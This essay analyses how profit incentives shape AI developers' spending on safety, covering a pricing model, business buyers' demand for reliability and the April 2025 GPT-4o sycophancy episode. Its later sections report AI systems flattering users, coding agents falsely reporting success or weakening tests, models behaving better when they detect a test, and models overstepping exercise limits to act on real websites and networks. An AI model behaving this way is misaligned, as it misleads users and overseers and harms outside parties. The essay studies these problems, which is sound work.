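# AI developers' commercial incentives: controllable systems versus the distribution of value

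## What a profit-seeking AI developer will and will not pay for

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models. Writers on AI policy call them developers. Developers spend money to make their systems safer by training models to refuse certain requests, testing them before release and watching for misuse afterwards. How much a developer spends on this work depends partly on what its leaders believe and what the law requires, and partly on what the company earns by doing it. Economics helps explain the effect of those earnings.

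### What developers sell, and to whom

The simplest product is a monthly subscription to a chat application, sold to individuals and offices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges individuals $20 a month for its basic plan and $100 or $200 for plans for heavier use. Businesses that build a model into their own software instead pay for each token they send to the model or receive from it. A token is a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than a word. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, lists Opus 5.5, a model for complex coding and professional work, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much.

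Developers also sell agents, which are models set up to do a job in many steps. A coding agent reads a customer's program files, edits them, runs the tests and returns the result for review. Customers mostly pay for agents through the same usage charges and subscriptions, though Anthropic adds $0.08 for each hour an agent it hosts is active. One task can involve many calls to the model, so a customer's bill grows with the work it hands over, even if no more of its employees use the product.

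Anthropic's revenue mix became public in October 2026, when the company filed for an IPO. It took in about $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, 79% from metered use and 21% from subscriptions, according to Sacra. Some 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. About 250 customers spent more than $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and the five largest accounted for roughly a quarter of all revenue (Fried, 2026, *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*). Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic and compete with it.

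OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started with consumers. They supplied about 60% of its revenue at the beginning of 2026, and businesses supplied 40%. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that most revenue now came from businesses, which she had not expected to happen before the end of the year. These figures come from IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Third-quarter revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion, and business sales doubled in the quarter, according to 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). In December OpenAI reportedly told its staff to put short-term revenue ahead of adding users, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) connects with the company's plans for a share sale.

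Advertisers are another kind of customer, and developers differ on whether to serve them. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and in the paid Go tier. Anthropic sells none and gave investors no sign that it plans to (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Google builds its Gemini models into its search engine, office software and phones, so some of its AI earnings presumably arrive as advertising or software revenue, and a split like Anthropic's would be hard to construct. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek let customers download their models and run them through other companies, so the money for a given task may go to someone other than the developer.

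### Doing what the customer wants

Nearly all of these buyers want a system that does what they ask. An AI system has intent alignment when it tries to do what the person or institution directing it wants. This differs from reliability, which means doing the task correctly and predictably under the conditions in which the system is used, because a system can try and fail. It differs even more from having good values.

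Suppose a landlord wants elderly tenants out of a rent-controlled building and asks an AI agent to write to them. The agent looks up each tenant's circumstances. It correctly infers that the landlord wants to frighten the tenants rather than serve valid legal notice, and it drafts letters hinting at evictions that no court would allow. The tenants leave. By the definition above, the agent was intent-aligned throughout, because it worked out what the landlord wanted and pursued it. It would have been unreliable if it had mixed up the addresses, and misaligned if it had sent two letters but reported sending forty to get a good rating. An agent with good values would have refused, and the landlord would have had reason to complain about the product.

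In practice a commercial model might well refuse him, at least if he put the request that bluntly. This is because the customer who types the request directs the model, but so does the developer who trained it and wrote the rules for its use. When the model refuses such a request, it does what the developer wants over what the customer wants. It therefore refuses only as far as the developer wants it to, which depends partly on how much refusals cost the developer.

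Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean, for example, agreement with human values in general or with the values people would hold after long reflection. Those aims are much harder to train for. Developers can collect thousands of judgements about whether a model has fixed a bug, because a person can check each fix in a few minutes, but they have no comparable way to grade an attempt to make society more just.

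### The investment rule

A safeguard is anything a developer does to make harm from its systems less likely, from extra testing to turning customers away. The private return on a safeguard is the part of its benefit that reaches the company paying for it, such as avoided lawsuits and refunds, or customers who stay or agree to a higher price. An externality is a harm or benefit of the company's action that falls on people who are not party to its sales, like the tenants in the building.

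A company that cares only about profit invests in a safeguard until the last dollar spent returns one dollar to the company. It does not count benefits to everyone else, however large.

Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on a monitor to stop its coding agent from damaging other people's computer systems, and the monitor would prevent $100 million of harm over its working life. Buying it would leave society $90 million better off, but the company's decision depends on how much of the $100 million it would otherwise have to bear itself.

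| Share of the harm the company bears | Private return | Cost | Result for the company | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 million | $10 million | gains $40 million | buys the monitor |
| 10% | $10 million | $10 million | breaks even | indifferent |
| 5% | $5 million | $10 million | loses $5 million | does not buy |

The monitor is equally effective in every row. The break-even share is the monitor's cost divided by the harm it prevents, here 10%. Below that share, the company does better without the monitor. At 5%, it saves $10 million and bears $5 million of the damage, while others bear the remaining $95 million.

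A developer can buy many safeguards in varying amounts. It can test a model for a week or for six months, for example, and the rule then determines how much it buys. Suppose the harm prevented grows with the square root of spending, so that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and the first $10 million still prevents $100 million of harm. A company that bore all the harm would spend $250 million and prevent $500 million of it. One that bore half would spend $62.5 million. At a 10% share it would spend $2.5 million, and at 5% about $600,000, which prevents $25 million of harm. The square root is an invented assumption, and a different curve would give different amounts. But a company with a small stake in the harm would still usually buy some safety, though much less than the people exposed to the harm would choose.

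Lost sales are also a cost, and they can be far larger than the engineering costs. Anthropic told investors that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It also warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Enforcement may still recover part of its cost. Fried writes that some outside experts attribute much of this use to distillation, which means querying a model on an enormous scale to train another model on its answers. If they are right, cutting those customers off also brings Anthropic a private return by protecting it from competitors.

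No developer fits the rule exactly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company plays down to investors both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The rule is still useful as a baseline for how much safety the profit motive alone would produce. Anything a developer does beyond that has to come from its convictions, its legal duties or outside pressure.

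### Putting deaths into the sum

The harm in the example was measured in dollars, but some of the harms that people fear from AI are deaths. To compare deaths with costs, governments use the value of a statistical life, which puts a price on a small reduction in the risk of death. In the United States it is about $10 million per death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people, and economists do not offer it as the worth of any particular person. By this measure, the $100 million of harm in the example equals ten expected deaths.

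*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, considers a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States. Judging by the value Americans place on their own lives, lowering its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth more than $1 trillion to them. (With about 340 million people, the reduction would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, worth some $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life.) Forethought treats the $1 trillion figure as a measure of latent demand and does not expect anyone to spend that much. A developer that achieved the reduction would have no way to charge everyone who benefited.

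### Four questions to ask of any safeguard

In practice, nobody knows what share of the harm a company bears or how many customers a safeguard would win or lose. Four questions help estimate these.

- Can a paying customer see the difference? A business finds out quickly if a coding agent breaks its software. It has a much poorer chance of finding out how the same agent would act in a situation that has not come up yet.
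- Can the company charge for it? Customers who notice an improvement still have to pay more for it, buy more or stay longer. Anthropic can charge twice as much for Opus 5.5 as for Sonnet 5.5, so buyers do pay for quality of some kinds. Competition limits how far this goes: price cuts on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, a figure that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, links to possible pressure from cheaper rivals.
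- Who bears the harm? Damage to a customer tends to find its way back to the developer through cancelled contracts and claims for compensation. Damage to a stranger comes back only if a court, a regulator or public anger brings it back.
- Does a rival gain if the company acts alone? A developer that delays a model or turns away a group of buyers may simply pass the sales to a competitor. The harm may then happen anyway, so the safeguard prevents less than the $100 million on paper while costing the company more. Mowshowitz finds this reasoning in Anthropic's filing: the company will accept embedded evaluators by itself, but on his reading it will slow the development of the most advanced models only if the whole industry does so.

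The claim under test is that the profit motive favours work on controlling AI over work on distributing its benefits and power fairly. On this view, customers can tell whether a system obeys them, pay for one that does, and suffer when it doesn't, so developers seeking profit will fund a good part of the work of keeping AI under control. They would fund little work on who holds power over AI, whether AI helps people examine their values, how developers treat AI systems that might have experiences, or who receives the gains, because the people with most at stake in those matters are seldom the ones paying. If the contrast is real, it affects where people who want to do good with limited money and time should put their effort.

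## How customers' demand pays for reliable and obedient systems

The best case for the profit motive begins with a training method that made language models better behaved and much easier to sell. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. At that stage the model contains a lot of information but is awkward to use. If someone types in a question, it may return a list of similar questions, because text on the web often continues that way.

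Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model answered many more requests, and the team trained it towards answers that the second model scored highly.

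Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model costs far less to run, so OpenAI could spend less on each answer and still please customers more. Leaving aside the contractors' pay, the tuning was also cheap, since tuning the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used in GPT-3's original training.

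Most of the requests came from people trying out an earlier version of the tuned models on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. The team left out requests from customers' finished products. Obedience improved most. When the researchers told the tuned model to write toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. In the terms of the landlord example, the training produced intent alignment, even for users with bad intentions.

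OpenAI made the tuned models the default for its paying software customers in January 2022 and trained ChatGPT, released that November, in nearly the same way. Other developers adopted the method. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of the human ranking with rankings by an AI model that follows a list of written principles, which is cheaper than paying people. Developers have since added training on tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

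It is hard to say how much of the commercial success came from this training, because ChatGPT was also free and had a simple chat window. The same method can also encourage sycophancy, where a system tells users what pleases them instead of what is true, because raters reward answers they like. Still, a developer in 2022 that wanted only to make money had good reason to pay for this kind of alignment work.

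### Tsoy's model of a market for safety

One profitable training method doesn't show how much safety a market will buy in general. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) calculates this for a simplified market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies. In Tsoy's example, the companies are travel agencies that use the model in a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but occasionally gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which leads to fines or damages the agency's reputation. Safety training makes such accidents rarer. Tsoy measures it by the number of training examples, which either the provider or the companies can pay for.

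The decisions come in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do. All the agencies benefit from it.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add to its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for travellers by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead and maximises profit. An agency's own examples count in full because they fit its business. The provider's examples are more general and count for less, so n of them are equivalent to n^ρ of the agency's own, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is one half, 10,000 general examples are equivalent to 100 specific ones.

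Accidents add b/k^β to the agency's cost per sale, where k is the combined amount of safety training behind its chatbot, from both sources. The agency's preferred amount is

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | combined safety training the agency wants, counted in examples of its own |
| b | accident cost per sale that more training could remove |
| β | how quickly accidents become rarer as examples accumulate |
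| A | profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one dollar |
| λ | price of one more example |

This is the investment rule of the previous section applied to a business customer that buys training examples.

If β is 1, doubling the number of examples halves the accidents, and the formula reduces to the square root of bA/λ. Suppose an example costs $10 and bA is $10 million, which is what accidents would cost an agency whose chatbot was trained on only one safety example. The agency then wants 1,000 examples, which cost $10,000, and the remaining accidents cost another $10,000.

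Now suppose courts start awarding four times as much for bad advice. The agency then wants 2,000 examples, twice as many as before. Its chatbot has half as many accidents, but each one costs four times as much, so the remaining losses double to $20,000.

The provider's contribution reduces the number of examples the agency buys. If the contribution is worth 600 examples, the agency buys 400 at first and 1,400 after the awards go up. If it's worth 2,500, the agency buys none in either case.

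Competition raises the agencies' spending on safety training through A. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from the other agencies. It counts those sales as a gain, but they mostly cancel out for the agencies as a group, so agencies that set a joint policy would choose less safety training.

Under Tsoy's formulas, if there are five agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β is again 1, each agency wants nearly twice as much safety training as would maximise the profits of the whole industry, including the provider. Each also wants about 9% more than would be best for the industry and the travellers together. Tsoy's measure counts what travellers gain from their purchases but leaves out the harm accidents do to them, so the 9% does not necessarily mean the agencies want too much safety.

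Extra competitors can also reduce safety. In a crowded market each agency sells less, so it has less profit to protect. If the number of agencies in the example rises from five to ten, the amount of training each one wants falls by about 22%. In Tsoy's model, competition is mainly an improvement over a cartel, which is no reason to expect that more competition is always safer.

In the main version of the model, the provider pays nothing when accidents happen. It earns a return on safety only by charging the agencies more for an AI system that saves them money. By the time they bargain, the provider has already paid for the training, and each agency keeps part of the saving. The provider may therefore do too little safety work, because it bears the full cost for only part of the benefit.

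Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, ρ is one half, and the agencies still add some examples of their own. The provider then does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry if it charges a flat fee on top of its running costs, and about an eighth if it charges a markup on every token. A markup makes each sale more expensive for the agency and loses it business to rivals, so the agency won't accept as large a fee in that form. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, though a large contract with volume discounts probably falls between these two cases.

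As long as the agencies add their own examples, a rise in accident costs doesn't lead the provider to do more training. An extra example from the provider saves an agency the price of one it would otherwise have bought, and that price hasn't changed. The provider responds to accident costs only when it does so much training that the agencies stop adding to it. This can happen when there are many agencies, because the same training serves all of them.

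Most AI markets have more than one provider. Tsoy argues that rival providers would bring fees down and leave safety spending about the same. With open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, an agency pays no fee for safety work, so the developer has no reason to add any, and the combined level of safety work is generally lower. This would apply to downloads of models from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, at least where those companies earn nothing from them.

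In the model, if a court shifts some of the existing accident costs from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and safety spending doesn't change. An increase in total accident costs usually raises safety spending, unless most of the new costs come from accidents that training can't prevent. Minimum safety standards also raise it, but a very strict standard can make the chatbot unprofitable, so that the agencies stop using it or the provider leaves the market.

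**Harms that cost the customer nothing.** The most important symbol for the wider argument is b, which includes only the accident costs that companies in the market bear. Suppose an agency's chatbot helps a stalker find out where a traveller is staying, and nobody links the chatbot to the stalker. For that kind of harm, b is zero, so the formula gives a k of zero. Neither the agency nor the provider then pays for training against it, however cheap the training is and however hard the agencies compete.

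Tsoy excludes catastrophes from the analysis. The formula would work badly anyway for losses too large for any company to pay, because a company can't lose more than it has. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never makes the model less useful, which leaves out the conflict between safety and usefulness that developers complain about most. The paper is theoretical, so its numbers illustrate a mechanism rather than estimate real companies' spending.

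### What business buyers do

Customers' demand gives developers a reason to make systems reliable only if buyers know roughly how often a system fails and what the failures cost them. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted that buyers would know this. They started from a standard result in the economics of product safety, that buyers who know how dangerous a product is will avoid it or pay less for it, which gives the maker a reason to improve it. But they expected buyers of complex AI systems to be much like airline passengers, who can't inspect the software that flies their aeroplane. If customers can't tell safe products from unsafe ones, a company has a reason to spend too little on safety.

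A business that buys an agent is better placed than an airline passenger, because it can test the agent on thousands of old cases where it already knows the right answer. It also has a lot to lose from some of the faults that worry safety researchers. A coding agent may hard-code the expected answers so that its program passes the tests, or report that it has finished work it never did. A bank that relies on this work will pay to avoid being cheated in this way. Research on making agents honest about small failures may carry over to more capable systems that could conceal more serious problems, though how far is uncertain.

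For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 cases in depth. Asked about their top priority in developing an agent, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Core technical performance includes robustness and the ability to handle more work as well as reliability, so the 38% doesn't measure demand for reliability alone. Still, far more respondents prioritized getting the system to work than deciding how to govern it.

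Companies also tend to limit and supervise their agents. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to judge the output. Some teams in the interviews gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could, for example, investigate a fault in a computer system and write a report for an engineer, but not change anything. Others tested an agent's changes in a closed copy of the system first, or kept agents for internal work, where mistakes matter less and an expert is nearby. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), a test of leading models on realistic workplace tasks, attributes these limits to models that were not yet reliable enough for long unsupervised work. Models have improved considerably since the survey, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

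More recent studies find the same caution. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software engineering. They placed each company's practice on a six-level scale. Nothing in regular production use got past the third level, although four companies were experimenting with more advanced agents. The researchers attributed this gap to difficulty with verification, since companies lacked information about the agents and had no accepted way of qualifying one for a job. Practitioners in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) reported that delays, invented answers and errors had lowered users' confidence, so their teams started agents on simple tasks and gave them more freedom in stages.

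This supervision costs money, so an agent's reliability affects what it costs to use. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a way to measure that cost. Its lead institution is Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers and so has an interest in the subject. For a given agent and job, the method tries different amounts of human checking and finds the cheapest arrangement that meets a set reliability target. In the tests, agents with nearly the same success rate when working alone could need quite different amounts of checking.

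An invented example shows what that could be worth. An insurer uses an agent on 10,000 claims a month. Checking a claim takes a clerk three minutes, so checking all of them takes 500 hours and costs $20,000 at $40 an hour. A second agent makes as many mistakes, but nearly all of them are in claims it marks as doubtful. With this agent, the insurer can meet its error limit by checking one claim in five, which costs $4,000. It could pay up to $16,000 a month more for the second agent and be no worse off. The developer could therefore earn a private return by training the agent to identify claims it might get wrong.

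To collect that return, the developer has to convince buyers that its agent is better, and no common standard exists for comparing agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) finds that each financial company still sets its own limits for what an agent may do. These companies include large users such as the American bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents, and the payments company Stripe, which merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents each week after a person has reviewed them. The paper proposes a shared format for stating and testing an agent's limits, which would let a bank compare products. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that companies require minimum scores for consistency and predictability before an agent moves from a trial to live use. It also warns that developers could learn to score well on such measures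 without fixing the underlying faults.

Buyers care about more than reliability. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 business decision makers in the first half of 2026, in which the top measures of success for AI were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). An unreliable agent will do badly on both, so these answers are consistent with strong demand for reliability. But they are also consistent with buyers accepting a few more errors for a much lower price.

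There is good evidence that unreliability slows the use of agents. The evidence on how much developers earn by fixing it is weaker, because it doesn't establish cause and effect. Surveys and interviews record what people say holds them back, but they don't measure how much more a company would pay for an agent that fails half as often. Opus 5.5 costs more than Sonnet 5.5, but it is also more capable, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the premium is for dependability. A good test would offer similar buyers two agents with the same abilities and different failure rates, or follow sales after an independent tester changed a product's score.

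### Safety as a selling point

Developers behave as if customers will pay for some kinds of protection. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produced. Such a promise moves a possible loss from the customer to the seller, which gives the seller its own reason to prevent that loss. It also removes a worry that might have stopped the purchase. However, lawyers understand copyright risk fairly well, so these promises are weak evidence of what a developer would promise for an agent that deletes a customer's database.

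Anthropic makes safety part of its brand. It told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that businesses choose Claude partly because the company builds it to follow written rules about safety and honesty, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). On the cover page, Anthropic presents its unusual governance as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". Independent trustees with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, though the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

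Anthropic's description of its habits as commercial strengths is weak evidence about customers, because a company selling shares has every reason to describe itself that way. The figure in Rijo's headline is about price. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, which Rijo calls one of the few concrete product figures in the document. Anthropic also lists drawbacks for buyers, including fabricated answers, changing usage limits, and the retirement of models that customers have built their work around. The first is a failure of the model and the others are failures of the supplier, so a business that wants a dependable system has to worry about both.

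The company's recent sales also suggest that practical quality matters more to customers than a reputation for safety. Revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when customers liked several Claude models less and were impressed by a rival OpenAI model. If he's right, that reputation was not enough to sustain the company's earlier growth rate. This is one close observer's judgement, and he also mentions a possible seasonal dip.

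Some customers want an obedient system and find a product less attractive when its developer restricts its use. The United States government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a security risk, as Nolan recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic is fighting the designation in court and has warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protections in their contracts.

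Developers also have reason to pay for control because they use their own systems. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model that misbehaves in this work could put weaknesses into the company's software or into the next model's training. This damage falls mostly on the developer, at least at first, so under the investment rule the developer should be willing to spend heavily to prevent it. But Nolan also reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. If that happens, even a developer that would bear all the damage will struggle to judge how much a safeguard is worth.

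## Where sales reward systems that only seem aligned

Customers can't inspect a model's aims, so they pay for answers they like or work that passes their checks. Developers train models on much the same evidence. When that evidence is misleading, a developer can earn more from a system that serves its users worse.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained each update with several reward signals, which scored whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers added a signal to this update based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment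 was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business idea. An honest answer gets 8 out of 10 from the main signal and 6 from users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If the thumbs ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.9. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 7.0. Changing that one weight is enough to produce a system that flatters users, even if the engineers didn't want one.

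OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss it. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

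The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Commercial pressure helped to cause the flattery. OpenAI had come to treat the share of users returning daily or weekly as an important measure, and it let good results on that measure outweigh its own experts' doubts. Commercial pressure also led OpenAI to fix part of the problem within days, much faster than a court or regulator could have acted. But the complaints came from users who found the flattery annoying. OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was itself too sycophantic. Going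 back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August.

Some users had liked the flattery, or at least kept coming back to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted almost 50 users who went through a mental health crisis while talking to the chatbot. Three of them died, and nine needed hospital treatment. The count doesn't establish how many of these crises the chatbot caused. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, so the company was bearing some of the cost of the harm.

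The pressure to increase engagement also returned. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal attached to his message was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI did retire GPT-4o in February 2026, despite protests from devoted users. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) puts at about 100,000 people, so retiring it probably cost little in sales.

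The A/B test is direct evidence that a more flattering model can bring users back, but it doesn't show how much flattery contributed, because HH differed from the other versions in several ways and the published accounts give no figure for its advantage. A better experiment would vary only the amount of flattery and follow users for months, since OpenAI blamed its mistake on short-term feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the episode, promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would work if people tire of flattery, but less well for those who come to depend on it.

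Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. But a company that judges its product by how often people return would count these users as successes.

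### Chatbots, companions and business agents

Engagement is most valuable in consumer products. A subscriber who talks to a chatbot every evening is less likely to cancel, and a frequent user of a free, ad-supported version sees more advertisements. In companion apps, emotional attachment is much of what the customer buys. Replika, which offers chatbot friends, was using OpenAI's language model in 2020, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings.

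Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues argued that adults should be free to use such products. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred outside developers from using its models for adult content. By late 2025 it was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT itself.

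The person who pays for a business agent is often not the person who reads its answers. An insurer gains nothing when an agent flatters its clerks, and it pays for long conversations in both tokens and wages. Metered pricing still creates a temptation for developers, because an agent that uses more tokens than a job needs brings in more revenue until the customer compares bills. Excessive token use is one of 17 things the AI safety firm Gray Swan now tracks, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

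In business use, the closest equivalent to flattery is a false report of success. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026) reports that Transluce, a research group, searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that lied about having finished a task or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. A customer who runs the code will often discover the problem and be angry rather than pleased, so developers have a stronger reason to fix false reports than flattery, at least where someone checks the work.

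### Faults that a trial can miss

Some faults harm too few users to show up in an A/B test. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 100,000 typical users would include about 70 such people. A new version could harm all 70 without visibly changing the average rating, especially if they liked it.

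Business buyers have the same difficulty. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every 100,000 jobs. A company that tries it on 10,000 old cases has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it then uses the agent for a million jobs a year, it should expect about ten disasters a year. It would have to test about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of catching the fault beforehand. Companies in Tsoy's model know what accidents cost them, but real companies don't account for a fault that nobody has seen.

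Larger trials help only if the agent behaves in a trial as it does at work. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent training from human feedback, doubts that it does. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said that AI systems can tell when they are being tested and are already adjusting to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

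*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that points the same way. It used a honeypot, a task where cheating is tempting and easy to detect. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a buyer's trial will understate cheating more the more obviously it is a test.

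Other faults appear only in jobs that most customers never give an agent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had switched on internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Assessing some earlier incidents, Anthropic judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That should reassure an insurer, but it also gives the insurer little reason to pay more for a model without the fault.

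Milder problems turned up closer to everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude worked around restrictions and acted on real websites in ways it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company described the real-world impact as minimal.

The company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). It had already tightened its testing after more serious incidents earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes an automatic detector that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. These measures contain a model without changing what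 it tends to do, and because they apply to testing, they lose the company few sales. The owners of the affected websites were not Anthropic's customers in these cases, so any harm to them was an externality.

### Training for the score

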